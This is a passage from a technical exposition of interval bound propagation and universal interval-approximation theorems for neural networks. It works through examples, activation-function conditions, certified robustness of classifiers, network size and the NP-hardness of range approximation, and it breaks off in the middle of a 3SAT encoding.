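Baader and colleagues' earlier example, f(x) = −x³ + 3x on [−2, 2] with δ = 8/5, illustrates the construction. The function falls from 2 at x = −2 to −2 at x = −1, rises to 2 at x = 1, and falls to −2 at x = 2. Five slices, each 4/5 high, cover this range, with levels at −2, −1.2, −0.4, 0.4, 1.2 and 2. The slope of f never exceeds 9 in absolute value, so on a grid with spacing 1/12, f changes by at most 9/12 between neighboring points. This is less than the slice height of 4/5, so the grid is fine enough.

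Slice 2 covers the values from −0.4 to 0.4. Its network, N₂, has to be 1 wherever f ≥ 1.2. Around the peak at x = 1, that holds from about 0.43 to about 1.48, and the smallest grid interval containing this range is [5/12, 3/2]. N₂ therefore equals 1 on [5/12, 3/2] and drops to 0 before the next grid points, 1/3 and 19/12. A second, narrow bump covers the high values near x = −2. N₂ is a poor copy of the slice. At x = 0.25, f is about 0.73, so the slice is already full, but N₂ is still 0. Such an error is acceptable because it is no larger than the height of one slice.

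On the box [−1, 1], where f runs from −2 to 2, the five networks behave as follows:

| Slice | Values covered | Network is 1 if f is at least | Network is 0 if f is at most | Interval on [−1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 to −1.2 | −0.4 | −2.8 | [0, 1] |
| 1 | −1.2 to −0.4 | 0.4 | −2 | [0, 1] |
| 2 | −0.4 to 0.4 | 1.2 | −1.2 | [0, 1] |
| 3 | 0.4 to 1.2 | 2 | −0.4 | [0, 1] |
| 4 | 1.2 to 2 | 2.8 | 0.4 | [0, 0] |

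Two rows need a comment. For slice 0, f never falls as low as −2.8, so the general guarantee does not apply, but all the bumps in N₀ are far from x = −1, and the network is 0 there anyway. For slice 4, f never reaches 2.8, so the list of grid boxes is empty and the network is zero everywhere. Adding up the intervals gives

N#([−1, 1]) = −2 + (4/5)·([0, 1] + [0, 1] + [0, 1] + [0, 1] + [0, 0]) = [−2, 6/5].

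The upper end is 4/5 below the true maximum, and this gap is entirely approximation error caused by the empty top slice. Interval analysis adds no error on this box. The first four networks are all 0 at x = −1 and all 1 at x = 1, so N actually takes the values −2 and 6/5, which are the ends of its interval output.

With such a large tolerance, the interval output can miss the true range completely. On the box [1/2, 1], f runs from 1.375 to 2. The networks for slices 0, 1 and 2 return [1, 1] there, N₃ returns [0, 1] and N₄ returns [0, 0], so the interval output is [0.4, 1.2]. Each end is still within 8/5 of the corresponding end of the true range, as the theorem requires.

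A smaller tolerance removes most of the error even though it adds many slices. For δ = 0.08, there are 100 slices, each 0.04 high, and the grid spacing has to shrink to about 1/225. On [−1, 1], the top network is again zero and the other 99 run from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 1, so the interval output is [−2, 1.96].

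## Which other activation functions work?

The ReLU construction extends to most activations in common use. Wang and colleagues keep its slices and grid but replace the bumps with indicator networks built from steps. With large enough weights, any function that levels off at two different heights can approximate these steps.

### Squashable activations

Wang and colleagues call an activation t squashable if at least one of these holds:

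- t never decreases, and it has finite limits a at minus infinity and b at plus infinity, with a < b.
- Constants, the input x, sums, constant multiples and copies of t are enough to build some function t′ with those properties.

The sigmoid qualifies directly, with limits 0 and 1. So do the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) and softsign, x/(1 + |x|), both with limits −1 and 1. The name comes from Hornik and colleagues, who called such functions "squashing".

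The ReLU grows without limit, so it needs the second route. The same is true of three smoother relatives:

- Softplus is ln(1 + eˣ).
- The exponential linear unit (ELU) is x for positive x and eˣ − 1 otherwise.
- Smooth ReLU is x − ln(ax + 1)/a for positive x and 0 otherwise, where a > 0 is a parameter.

The formula t′(x) = t(1 − t(−x)) works for all four activations. Each activation t never decreases, has a finite limit L at minus infinity, and grows without bound at plus infinity. As x increases, t(−x) never increases, so 1 − t(−x) never decreases, and neither does t′(x). As x goes to minus infinity, t(−x) goes to plus infinity, so 1 − t(−x) goes to minus infinity and t′(x) tends to L. As x goes to plus infinity, t(−x) tends to L, so t′(x) tends to t(1 − L).

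| Activation t | L | Left limit of t′ | Right limit of t′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | t(1) = 1 |
| Softplus | 0 | 0 | t(1) = ln(1 + e) ≈ 1.31 |
| ELU | −1 | −1 | t(2) = 2 |
| Smooth ReLU, a = 1 | 0 | 0 | t(1) = 1 − ln 2 ≈ 0.31 |

For the ReLU, t′ is a ramp that rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0. In every case, subtracting a and dividing by b − a moves the limits to 0 and 1. From here on, t stands for the rescaled function.

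### From a step to an indicator network

Since t has limits 0 and 1, for any small error θ > 0 there is a distance D such that t(x) is within θ of 1 for x ≥ D and within θ of 0 for x ≤ −D. Wang and colleagues multiply the input by μ = 2D/ε, where ε is the grid spacing (not the perturbation radius, which is also written ε elsewhere). The stretched function t(μx) is within θ of 1 for x ≥ ε/2 and within θ of 0 for x ≤ −ε/2, so nearly all of its rise from 0 to 1 happens within one grid step.

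The paper gives no values for D, but they are easy to calculate. The sigmoid reaches 0.95 at x = ln 19, so it needs D ≈ 2.94 for θ = 0.05. With a grid spacing of 0.1, μ is about 59.

Two steps make an indicator for one coordinate. If the grid box G has the side [a, b] in that coordinate, let

h(x) = t(μ(x + ε/2 − a)) − t(μ(x − ε/2 − b)).

The first term rises from near 0 to near 1 half a grid step before a, and the second cancels it by making the same rise half a grid step after b. For x in [a, b], the first term is within θ of 1 and the second within θ of 0, so h(x) is between 1 − 2θ and 1. One grid step or more outside [a, b], the two terms are both near 0 or both near 1, so h(x) is between −θ and θ.

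The coordinates now have to be combined. Baader and colleagues took a minimum, which was the laborious part of their proof. Wang and colleagues add the coordinates up and squash the result once more:

N_G(x) = t(μ(H₁(x₁) + … + Hₘ(xₘ) + ε/2)), where Hᵢ = hᵢ − (1 − 2θ).

The shift by 1 − 2θ makes every Hᵢ slightly positive inside the box, by at most 2θ. If a coordinate is outside, its Hᵢ is close to −1, which outweighs the small positive contributions of all the others. The sum is therefore positive only if every coordinate is inside, so the network computes a logical AND. The paper's text calls it an OR, but that must be a slip, because an OR would also be near 1 at points where just one coordinate is inside.

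The new indicator is simpler and smaller. It uses 2m + 1 copies of t. With ReLUs, each copy of t′ takes two neurons, so the indicator needs 4m + 2 neurons, compared with 10m − 3 for the bump of Baader and colleagues.

### Why the interval bounds hold

The formula for h contains x twice, so the dependency problem returns. On a wide interval that covers [a, b] and its surroundings, both terms range over nearly all of [0, 1], so interval subtraction gives roughly [−1, 1], although h is hardly ever below 0. The loose lower bound doesn't affect the proof, which uses only the upper bound. Because both terms stay in [0, 1], the upper bound on h never exceeds 1 for any input interval.

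Suppose first that the input box B lies inside G. The i-th side of B then lies in [aᵢ, bᵢ], so the first term of hᵢ has bounds in (1 − θ, 1] and the second has bounds in [0, θ). The lower bound on hᵢ is above 1 − 2θ, so the lower bound on every Hᵢ is above 0. After the shift, the input to the last step is therefore above ε/2, and N_G#(B) lies in (1 − θ, 1].

Now let B lie wholly outside the neighbourhood of G, which is G enlarged by one grid step on every side. Because B and the neighbourhood are both boxes, some coordinate j separates them. On that side of B, hⱼ has an upper bound below θ, so Hⱼ has one below 3θ − 1. Each of the other m − 1 coordinates may have a very wide interval, but its Hᵢ has an upper bound of at most 2θ. In total, the sum is below

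3θ − 1 + 2(m − 1)θ = (2m + 1)θ − 1.

If θ is at most 1/(4m + 2), this is at most −1/2. The grid spacing is less than 1/2 by choice, so the sum stays below −ε even after rounding up. The argument of the last step is therefore below −ε/2, and N_G#(B) lies in [0, θ).

The step from "outside the neighbourhood" to "separated along some coordinate" holds only for boxes. An L-shaped set of inputs can bend around a corner of G without touching G's neighbourhood, but still overlap G's range in both coordinates. Interval analysis would replace the L with its bounding box, which may contain G, and the analysis would then give no useful bound.

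The proof establishes only that N_G#(B) lies in [0, 1] when the box B straddles the edge of G. This is the same guarantee as for the ReLU bump, except that the values inside and outside are now off by up to θ, because a function like the sigmoid never reaches its limits.

### Thinner slices and a small θ

The rest of the construction follows the ReLU version closely. The network for slice k adds up the indicators of all grid boxes on which f lies above the slice, subtracts 1/2, and applies the stretched t again:

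Nₖ(x) = t(μ(ΣN_G(x) − 1/2)).

This last step replaces the clip in the ReLU network. By the same argument as for that network, the bounds on Nₖ are within θ of 1 if f is well above the slice on all of B, and within θ of 0 if f is well below it on all of B.

Small errors now occur in every slice, and there may be thousands of slices. In the ReLU proof, the slices near the ends of the true range could move each end of the interval output outward by at most two slice heights, so a height of δ/2 was enough. Here each of the other slices also adds an error of up to θ. Wang and colleagues choose θ so that these errors add up to at most one more slice height. The total is then three heights, so the slices have to be δ/3 high. This figure is just a convenient choice, because a smaller θ would allow slices almost δ/2 high.

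Their θ is the smallest of three numbers, each of which guards a different sum:

- 1/(K + 1), where K is the index of the top slice. There are K + 1 slices, so their leaks add up to at most one slice height.
- 1/(4m + 2), where m is the number of inputs. This stops the coordinates that are inside a grid box from outvoting the one that is outside. With θ = 0.05 and 20 inputs, for example, the upper bound on the sum could reach 1.05 even though one coordinate has failed.
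- 1/(4|𝒢|), where |𝒢| is the number of grid boxes. A slice network may add up nearly all the indicators, and this keeps their combined leak below 1/4, safely under the threshold of 1/2.

The order of the choices matters. The tolerance δ fixes the slice height, and the slice height and the steepness of f together fix the grid. The grid determines |𝒢|, which helps determine θ, and one can choose D and μ only after θ is fixed.

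### What a small θ costs

On the unit cube the third number is always the smallest, because there are more grid boxes than slices or inputs. For example, when f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂)/2 on the unit square and δ = 0.33, the slices are 0.11 high and a grid spacing of 0.1 is fine enough. There are ten slices, so the first number is 1/10, and with two inputs the second is also 1/10. Each side of the square contains 55 grid intervals, which makes 55² = 3,025 grid boxes. The third number is therefore 1/12,100, so θ can be at most 1/12,100.

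How much this matters depends on how fast the activation approaches its limits. For the sigmoid, D = ln(1/θ − 1), so dividing θ by ten adds only about 2.3 to D. In this example, D is about 9.4 and μ is about 188. Softsign, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, approaches its limits much more slowly. It needs D = 1/(2θ) − 1, so in this example D is 6,049 and μ is 120,980. The ReLU ramp reaches both limits exactly, so D = 1 is enough for every θ, and μ is 20.

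The theorem holds for all of these activations, but it puts no limit on the size of the weights. A network with weights in the hundreds of thousands for such a simple function is very different from any network that training produces.

### Two conditions hidden in the proof

The proof treats t′ as a single activation with exact interval bounds. In the network, however, t′ is a formula made of several copies of t, and interval analysis bounds it one operation at a time. For t(1 − t(−x)), this loses no precision because x appears only once.

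But the definition of squashable does not require such a formula. R(x) − R(x − 1) also never decreases and has the limits 0 and 1. On [10, 20], where it always equals 1, interval analysis returns [10, 20] − [9, 19] = [−9, 11], so a network built on this version of t′ would fail.

With the ReLU, one can pick the better formula, but for the leaky ReLU the published proof has a gap. The leaky ReLU t(x) is x for positive x and αx otherwise, with α between 0 and 1. The difference t(x) − t(x − 1) rises from α to 1, so the leaky ReLU is squashable by the definition. But this formula has the same loose bounds, and no formula that contains x only once can replace it, because a chain of leaky ReLUs, scalings and shifts is either constant or takes every real value, so it never levels off at two different heights.

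A footnote in the paper states that the construction needs t to have limits but not to be monotonic. This is true if t stays between those limits, which the proof also assumes, but two popular activations break that assumption.

The Gaussian error linear unit (GELU) is x·Φ(x), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The sigmoid linear unit (SiLU) is x·σ(x). Both resemble the ReLU, but for negative x they dip below zero, to a minimum of about −0.17 for GELU and −0.28 for SiLU, then return towards zero as x decreases further. The formula t(1 − t(−x)) still has finite limits, 0 and t(1), but it overshoots both. When the limits are rescaled to 0 and 1, its values range from about −0.20 to 1.22 for GELU and from −0.38 to 1.37 for SiLU.

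Two parts of the proof then fail:

- In the indicator network, a coordinate with a wide interval can now contribute up to 0.42 for GELU, where the proof allowed it only 2θ. With four inputs, three such coordinates can outvote the one that is outside.
- In the final sum, every slice in the middle of the true range has the interval [−0.20, 1.22] in place of [0, 1]. The interval output is therefore too wide by about a fifth of the true range at each end, and making the slices thinner does not help.

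At any single point, the final sum overshoots much less, because only the few slices in transition there can overshoot. Interval addition instead adds up the overshoots of all the slices, as if they happened at once. So the footnote does not extend the proof to GELU and SiLU, at least not with the formula that works for the other ReLU-like activations.

### A step made by repetition

These failures come from the way the proof makes steps, and a different way avoids them. That method comes from *Minimum width for universal approximation using squashable activation functions* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which is about how few neurons per layer a deep network can have and still approximate every function. They found that the minimum is the number of inputs or the number of outputs, whichever is larger, except when both are one.

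They define "squashable" differently. Their definition requires that a chain of single neurons can approximate a step on any closed and bounded interval, except in a small gap around the jump, while strictly increasing and staying between 0 and 1. The activation must also have a point where its derivative is continuous and non-zero. There is no condition on limits at infinity. Their theorem covers only the average error of a network's values over all points, so it doesn't establish anything about interval bounds.

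Their steps come from applying an S-shaped function repeatedly. Suppose a chain of neurons computes an increasing function on [0, 1] that fixes 0 and 1, lies below the diagonal up to some point c, and lies above it afterwards. Each application lowers values between 0 and c and raises values between c and 1. After enough applications, nearly all values below c are close to 0 and nearly all values above c are close to 1.

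This is what the interval proof needs. In a chain of single neurons, the input appears only once, so interval analysis is exact as long as the rule for the activation returns its exact range on every interval. The values also stay within [0, 1]. Because the domain is bounded, every interval that reaches a step in the construction of Wang and colleagues is bounded too, so a step on a bounded interval is enough. Replacing t(μx) with such steps extends the interval theorem to every activation that is squashable in the sense of Shin and colleagues, although their paper is not about interval analysis.

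GELU and SiLU are in this wider class, because each has a stretch where it increases and changes from convex to concave (for GELU, around x = √2). In *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) note that the exact interval rule is efficient to compute for all activations with finitely many rising and falling pieces, which include GELU and SiLU. The leaky ReLU is also in the class, because Shin and colleagues show that a kink is enough if the slopes on its two sides differ but have the same sign.

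The two definitions differ on periodic activations such as the sine, which is not squashable in the original sense. Any function of one variable built from sines, sums and multiples is a linear term plus an almost periodic function, meaning one whose values recur arbitrarily closely at ever more distant points. Such a function can have finite limits at both ends only if it is constant. But on the bounded interval [−1, 1], sin(πx/2) rises from −1 to 1 in an S-shape, and applying it repeatedly produces a step. The interval theorem therefore also holds for the sine.

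### Are polynomials excluded?

Wang and colleagues argue that the interval theorem cannot hold for polynomial activation functions, because it implies the classical universal approximation theorem, which fails for polynomials by a result of Leshno and colleagues. But that result covers networks with one hidden layer, while the interval theorem allows any depth.

Depth matters here because each added layer can raise the degree of the polynomials the network computes. Kidger and Lyons (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Deep Narrow Networks*, proved that deep networks with any polynomial activation that is not affine (a straight line) can approximate every continuous function on a compact set. The simplest case is the activation x². A network can use squares to compute products, since xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. Products and sums give every polynomial, and polynomials can approximate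 any continuous function on a compact set.

That proof alone does not answer the interval question, because the interval bounds on its networks can be loose. For x and y in [0, 1], the product formula gives the bounds [−1/4, 1], while the true range is [0, 1].

Repeated squaring can produce steps that meet every requirement of the interval proof. Two squares in a chain compute 1 − (1 − x²)², which increases from 0 to 1 on [0, 1] and crosses the line y = x at x ≈ 0.618. Applying this function six times takes 0.5 to about 0.0008 and 0.75 to more than 0.99999. Every operation in the chain is monotone on [0, 1], so the interval bounds are exact.

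Polynomials are not squashable in the sense of Wang and colleagues, because every network built from them is itself a polynomial, and a polynomial with finite limits is constant. Shin and colleagues prove that the wider class contains every analytic function (one that equals its Taylor series near each point) except the affine ones. It therefore includes the non-affine polynomials, the sine and the exponential.

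In exact real arithmetic, affine activations are an exception, because a network built from them is affine and cannot approximate a curved function, even when its inputs are single points rather than intervals. For networks that compute in floating-point arithmetic, Hwang and colleagues prove an interval theorem that covers even the identity, t(x) = x.

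## Does the theorem guarantee certifiably robust classifiers?

The interval theorem is about a function's values, which a classifier uses only to pick a class. Wang and colleagues apply the theorem to classifiers. They argue that if a continuous function classifies a set of inputs robustly, then some network makes the same predictions on those inputs, and IBP can certify every one of them. Their proof for two classes holds for any finite set of inputs. Their proof for several classes contains an error, but a small change repairs it.

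### Two classes

Let f be a continuous function on a compact domain C. Values below 0.5 stand for one class, and values of 0.5 or more for the other. Let M be a set of points in C. The perturbation box of a point in M is the l-infinity ball of radius ε around it. We call f ε-robust on M if its class is constant on each box. A network N is ε-provably robust on M if IBP certifies each box B, meaning that N#(B) lies entirely below 0.5 or entirely at or above it.

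Suppose f is ε-robust on M and never equals 0.5 on the perturbation boxes. Wang and colleagues prove that, for any squashable activation, some network N gives every point in M the same class as f and is ε-provably robust on M.

The proof is short. Let the margin δ′ be the smallest distance between f and 0.5 over the perturbation boxes. Choose a tolerance δ < δ′, and let N be a δ-interval approximation of f.

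- If f is below 0.5 on a box B, its maximum there is at most 0.5 − δ′. The upper end of N#(B) is then at most 0.5 − δ′ + δ, which is less than 0.5.
- If f is above 0.5 on B, its minimum there is at least 0.5 + δ′. The lower end of N#(B) is then at least 0.5 + δ′ − δ, which is more than 0.5.

IBP therefore certifies every box. The centre of each box lies inside it, so N also agrees with f on M.

IBP certifies the same network on more boxes than the proof requires. It succeeds on every box in C where f stays more than δ away from 0.5, even if the box's centre is not in M.

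### An example with three points

The earlier tent function, extended by zero on both sides, is f(x) = max(0, 1 − |x − 1|) on [−1, 3]. Let M contain the points 0, 1 and 2, and let ε = 0.3. The function puts 1 in the upper class and the other two points in the lower class.

The earlier formula for the tent, R(1 − R(x − 1) − R(1 − x)), also computes this f exactly, but its bounds are loose on the middle box:

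| Point | Perturbation box | True range of f | Interval output of the formula | Theorem's guarantee for δ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [−0.3, 0.3] | [0, 0.3] | [0, 0.3] | inside [−0.15, 0.45] |
| 1 | [0.7, 1.3] | [0.7, 1] | [0.4, 1] | inside [0.55, 1.15] |
| 2 | [1.7, 2.3] | [0, 0.3] | [0, 0.3] | inside [−0.15, 0.45] |

IBP cannot certify the middle point with this formula because the lower bound of 0.4 is below 0.5. The margin is 0.2, so a tolerance of 0.15 is small enough for the theorem to guarantee a network that IBP can certify on all three boxes.

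For three points, it is easy to write down a network that passes:

N(x) = R(1 − R(10(0.7 − x)) − R(10(x − 1.3))).

This is a tent with a flat top. On [0.7, 1.3] both inner ReLUs are zero, so the interval output is [1, 1]. On each of the other two boxes, one inner ReLU is at least 4, so the interval output is [0, 0].

The flat-topped network is not a 0.15-interval approximation of f, since it equals 1 at x = 0.7, where f is 0.7. Certification requires less than interval approximation, because the bounds only have to fall on the correct side of 0.5. The ReLU construction can also take advantage of this weaker requirement. It needs only a single slice, placed in the middle of the gap between 0.5 − δ′ and 0.5 + δ′, with a height of one third of that gap. If the grid is fine enough that f changes by at most this height over one step, the network for that slice alone returns exactly [0, 0] on every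 box of the lower class and [1, 1] on every box of the upper class.

A large margin therefore doesn't help if f is also very steep. Multiplying f − 0.5 by ten makes the margin ten times larger, but f then changes ten times as much over each grid step, so the grid has to be just as fine.

### When the margin is positive

In the example, the margin is 0.5 − ε for every radius ε below 0.5. At ε = 0.49 it is 0.01, and at ε = 0.5 the boxes touch. The theorem allows a different network for each radius. Mirman and colleagues prove that, for a dataset of three points on a line, no single ReLU network works for all boxes up to the point where they touch.

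For a fixed radius, the margin is positive whenever M is finite, because the perturbation boxes then form a closed and bounded set. A continuous function that never equals 0.5 on such a set stays at least some positive distance from 0.5. The same reasoning applies if M is infinite but compact.

The proof can fail for other infinite sets. In the tent example, again with ε = 0.3, let M be all the points from 0 up to, but not including, 0.2. Each perturbation box ends short of 0.5, so f stays below 0.5 on all of them. But the boxes come arbitrarily close to 0.5, so the distances have no positive minimum, and no tolerance δ is small enough for the proof. The published theorem allows any subset M of the domain, and its proof assumes without justification that a positive minimum exists. The omission has little practical effect because M is typically a finite set, such as a list of images, as Wang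 and colleagues note.

If M is finite, the assumption that f never equals 0.5 is unnecessary. Even if f equals 0.5 somewhere in a box of the upper class, it stays below 0.5 by at least a fixed positive gap on all boxes of the lower class. Adding half of this gap to f ensures that f does not equal 0.5 on any box and leaves the classes unchanged.

### Several classes

With several classes, f has one score per class. Approximating these scores directly is not enough, as we saw in the earlier example with logits h + 1 and h.

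Wang and colleagues therefore change the function that the network has to approximate. They keep the absolute value of the winning score and set all the others to zero:

f̂(x) = (0, …, |fᵢ(x)|, …, 0), where class i wins at x.

If class i is the predicted class throughout a box, the other coordinates of f̂ are zero there. With a small enough δ, the interval for class i then lies above all the others.

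The interval theorem requires a continuous function, and the paper states that f̂ is continuous whenever f is. This is false wherever two non-zero scores tie for first place. For f(x) = (x, 1 − x) on [0, 1], the second class wins just below x = 0.5, and the first coordinate of f̂ is 0. Just above x = 0.5, the first class wins and that coordinate is slightly more than 0.5. This jump makes f̂ discontinuous, so the theorem does not apply to it.

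The paper assumes that there are no ties. But if f has no ties anywhere on a connected domain such as the unit cube, the same class wins everywhere, because the winner cannot change along a path without a tie. A smaller problem is that if the winning score is 0, every coordinate of f̂ is 0, so f̂ does not identify the winning class.

A different target, which is not in the paper, repairs the proof. Give each class its lead over the best other class, or zero if it is not ahead:

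gᵢ(x) = max(0, fᵢ(x) − the largest other score at x).

The function g is continuous, because maxima and differences of continuous functions are continuous. At most one of its coordinates is non-zero at any point, since only one class can be ahead of all the others. In the example, g(x) = (max(0, 2x − 1), max(0, 1 − 2x)), and both coordinates fall continuously to 0 at the tie. For the logits h + 1 and h, g is the constant (1, 0).

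The rest of the proof now works. Let M be finite or compact, and suppose that f is ε-robust on M with no ties for first place inside the perturbation boxes. The winner's lead then has a positive minimum δ′ over those boxes. (Wang and colleagues take their minimum over the whole domain, which would not work here because the lead shrinks to zero near every tie.) Choose δ < δ′/2, and let N be a δ-interval approximation of g. On a box where class i wins, the lower bound for class i is at least δ′ − δ > δ′/2 and the upper bound for every other class is at most δ < δ′/2, so IBP certifies the box.

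### Perturbations in other norms

The l-infinity norm suits interval analysis because its balls are boxes, so IBP can start from exactly the set of inputs that the robustness claim covers.

An l2 ball of radius r contains the points whose Euclidean distance from x is at most r. The smallest box around it has sides of length 2r, and with m inputs its corners are √m·r from x. For a 28 by 28 pixel image of a handwritten digit, m is 784, so the corners are 28r from x. A function can therefore be robust on the ball and still change class many times inside the box.

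If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, an l2 perturbation of size r = 1 can turn one pixel from black to white, or change all 784 pixels by 1/28 each. But the enclosing box allows every pixel to change by up to 1 at once, so it contains every possible image. IBP can certify this box only if the network puts all images in the same class.

Baader and colleagues propose covering the l2 ball with smaller boxes. This avoids the problem, but in high dimensions it requires an enormous number of boxes, and IBP must be run on each one.

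Suppose f keeps the same class out to a radius R slightly larger than r, and nothing is known beyond R. Every box in the cover must then lie inside the ball of radius R. The largest box that fits is a cube with side length 2R/√m, and dividing the volume of the ball of radius r by the volume of this cube gives a lower bound on the number of boxes. For m = 784 and R = 1.1r, the bound is about 10²¹³. Even for R = 2r it is about 2.6 billion, and an actual cover needs more because boxes overlap and stick out of the smaller ball.

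Computing the range of the first linear layer exactly over the l2 ball would not tighten the intervals in either team's construction, because every neuron in that layer reads only one input. For a neuron that computes w·x + b, the exact range extends r·‖w‖₂ to each side of its centre, where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the weight vector. If the neuron reads only one input, IBP computes the same interval from the enclosing box. The exact calculation does help when a neuron reads many inputs. For example, a neuron that adds up all 784 inputs gets an interval 28 times narrower than the one IBP computes.

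### Where the robust function comes from

The existence theorem starts from a function f that is already robust on the chosen points. For a fixed, finite list of labelled inputs, such a function is easy to find as long as no two perturbation boxes with different labels overlap. With two classes, let d₀(x) be the distance from x to the nearest box of the lower class, and d₁(x) the distance to the nearest box of the upper class. The function

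f(x) = d₀(x) / (d₀(x) + d₁(x))

is continuous, equals 0 on every box of the lower class and 1 on every box of the upper class, and so has a margin of 0.5.

This works for any labels, including random ones. At ε = 8/255, two boxes are disjoint if the images differ by at least 17 of the 255 steps in some colour value. If every pair of training images with different labels meets this condition, some network classifies every training image as labelled, and IBP certifies all of them. A network fitted to random labels in this way would be useless on new images. So the existence of a network with perfect certified accuracy on a known set of images is very little evidence that anyone can build a useful classifier.

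On an unseen image, the network approximates f. IBP can certify the image if f stays far enough from 0.5 on the image's perturbation box. Certification proves that the predicted class does not change inside the box, but that class is correct only if f is correct there.

Baader and colleagues suggest a stronger reading, in which f is the ground-truth classifier of a dataset such as CIFAR-10, which they assume is continuous. They conclude that IBP can check stability around every input in the data distribution. But a function that returns only class labels cannot be continuous on the whole unit cube unless it is constant. So f has to be a score that passes through 0.5 between the classes, and no network that follows f closely can be certified around an image where the score is 0.5. Their conclusion therefore requires a gap between the classes wide enough that no natural image's perturbation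 box reaches the decision boundary.

There is some evidence of such a gap. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports that, in four image datasets, images of different classes are much further apart than the perturbations researchers usually test. The paper also proves that a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust if the whole data distribution is separated in this way. However, the measurements cover only the images in those datasets, and other images from the same distribution could be closer together. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) points instead to human vision, which is accurate and unaffected by small perturbations.

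Even if a robust function exists for the whole distribution, a finite sample may not be enough to find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* proves that, for any dataset size, there is a family of data distributions on which any learning algorithm given that much data achieves less than 51% robust accuracy on average. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs classified correctly under every allowed perturbation. Every distribution in the family has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, and learning a classifier that is accurate on unperturbed inputs is easy.

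## How large is the network, and how hard is it to construct?

The network constructed in the theorem's proof is far too large to build for inputs the size of an image. Most functions of many variables need enormous networks even for approximation at single points, so this size alone does not show that tight interval bounds are hard to achieve. The difficulty added by the intervals is clearer when a small network already computes the function. Wang and colleagues prove that converting such a network into one with tight interval bounds is NP-hard.

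### Counting the neurons

Both constructions use one indicator network per grid box. For m inputs, each indicator needs 4m + 2 ReLUs in Wang and colleagues' version and 10m − 3 in Baader and colleagues' version. The larger number comes from 2m ramps with one ReLU each, 2m − 1 pairwise minima with four each, and one final ReLU. Baader and colleagues count only 6m − 1, which allows two ReLUs per minimum, although their formula for the minimum uses four. For a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, each indicator needs 3,138 ReLUs in the first construction and 7,837 in the second.

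This difference matters little beside the number of indicators. If the grid divides each axis into k cells, the k + 1 grid points on an axis are the ends of k(k + 1)/2 different intervals, so there are

(k(k + 1)/2)ᵐ

grid boxes. A pointwise approximation needs only the kᵐ cells. With 784 inputs and k = 2, there are about 10³⁷⁴ grid boxes and 10²³⁶ cells.

Even a grid with k = 2 cells per axis is too coarse to be useful. It suffices only if f changes by at most δ/2 over half the width of the cube, but then f varies by at most δ over the whole cube, and a constant function would approximate it well enough. If f changes by at most L times the l-infinity distance between two points, the ReLU construction needs a grid spacing of δ/(2L), or k = 2L/δ.

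These counts are upper bounds, because a slice network needs indicators only for the maximal boxes on its list, those not contained in any other listed box. An input box inside a non-maximal box also lies inside a maximal one, whose indicator is already near 1 there. This saves many neurons in low dimensions. The earlier example f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂)/2 with δ = 0.33 had 3,025 grid boxes and ten slices, which gives up to 302,500 neurons at ten ReLUs per indicator. But the ten slices have only 44 maximal boxes in total, so fewer than 500 neurons are enough.

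In high dimensions, the saving is too small to help. For the average of 784 inputs, with the same tolerance and grid, one of the middle slices has more than 10⁷⁸¹ maximal boxes. But the formula (x₁ + … + x₇₈₄)/784 contains each input only once, so IBP is exact on it without any ReLUs. The size of the construction is therefore a poor guide to how large a network a function needs.

### Functions that need large networks anyway

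Some functions need exponentially large networks even if we ignore interval bounds. Let δ = 0.1, and place pyramids in the m-dimensional unit cube. Each pyramid is slightly more than 0.2 high and falls to zero with slope 1 in the l-infinity distance, so its base is a cube with sides slightly longer than 0.4. Two pyramids fit along each axis, so 2ᵐ fit in the whole cube. Including or omitting each one gives 2^(2ᵐ) different functions.

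Any two of these functions differ by more than 2δ at the peak of some pyramid, so no network is within δ of both. Each function therefore needs its own network, and some of these networks take at least 2ᵐ bits to write down. For 784 inputs, that is about 10²³⁶ bits. The argument uses only values at single points, so the same lower bound applies even with a complete verifier.

Functions of practical interest are presumably not like this, since trained networks of ordinary size compute many of them. So suppose that a network N₀ of moderate size computes the target exactly. N₀ then solves the classical approximation problem, and the remaining task is to find a second network that is close to N₀ and has tight interval bounds.

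### Range approximation

To study how hard the network is to construct, Wang and colleagues use a simpler problem called range approximation. Let N₀ be a network that maps the unit cube [0, 1]ᵐ to [0, 1], and let l and u be its minimum and maximum there. The problem is to find numbers a and b with a within δ of l and b within δ of u.

Range approximation is easier than building a δ-interval approximation of N₀, because it concerns only one box, the whole cube, and allows any method of finding a and b. Anyone who has a δ-interval approximation can solve it with one run of IBP on the cube. So if range approximation is hard, constructing a δ-interval approximation is hard too.

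To say how hard it is, Wang and colleagues use the standard classes of yes-or-no problems:

- P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows at most like a fixed power of the length of the input.
- NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. One example is satisfiability, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a logical formula true. The assignment is the proof.
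- coNP contains the problems in which every "no" has such a proof. One example is whether a formula is a tautology, meaning that it is true under every assignment. A single failing assignment proves that it is not.

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and coNP-hardness is defined the same way for coNP. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, in which case no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

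Wang and colleagues prove that range approximation is both NP-hard and coNP-hard if δ < 1/2. If δ ≥ 1/2, the problem is trivial, because the answer a = b = 1/2 is correct for every network with values in [0, 1].

The problem is as hard with a tolerance of 0.49 as with one of 0.001, because a network can end in a steep step that stretches a small gap between two cases over almost all of [0, 1]. This was not obvious in advance, since many optimisation problems that are NP-hard to solve exactly have fast algorithms for approximate solutions.

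### Encoding a formula as a network

The proof of NP-hardness starts from 3SAT, the satisfiability problem for formulas in a particular form. A literal is a variable or its negation, a clause is three literals joined by OR, and the formula is a list of clauses joined by AND. An example with k = 2 clauses is

(X₁ ∨ ¬X₂ ∨ X₃) ∧ (¬X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₄).

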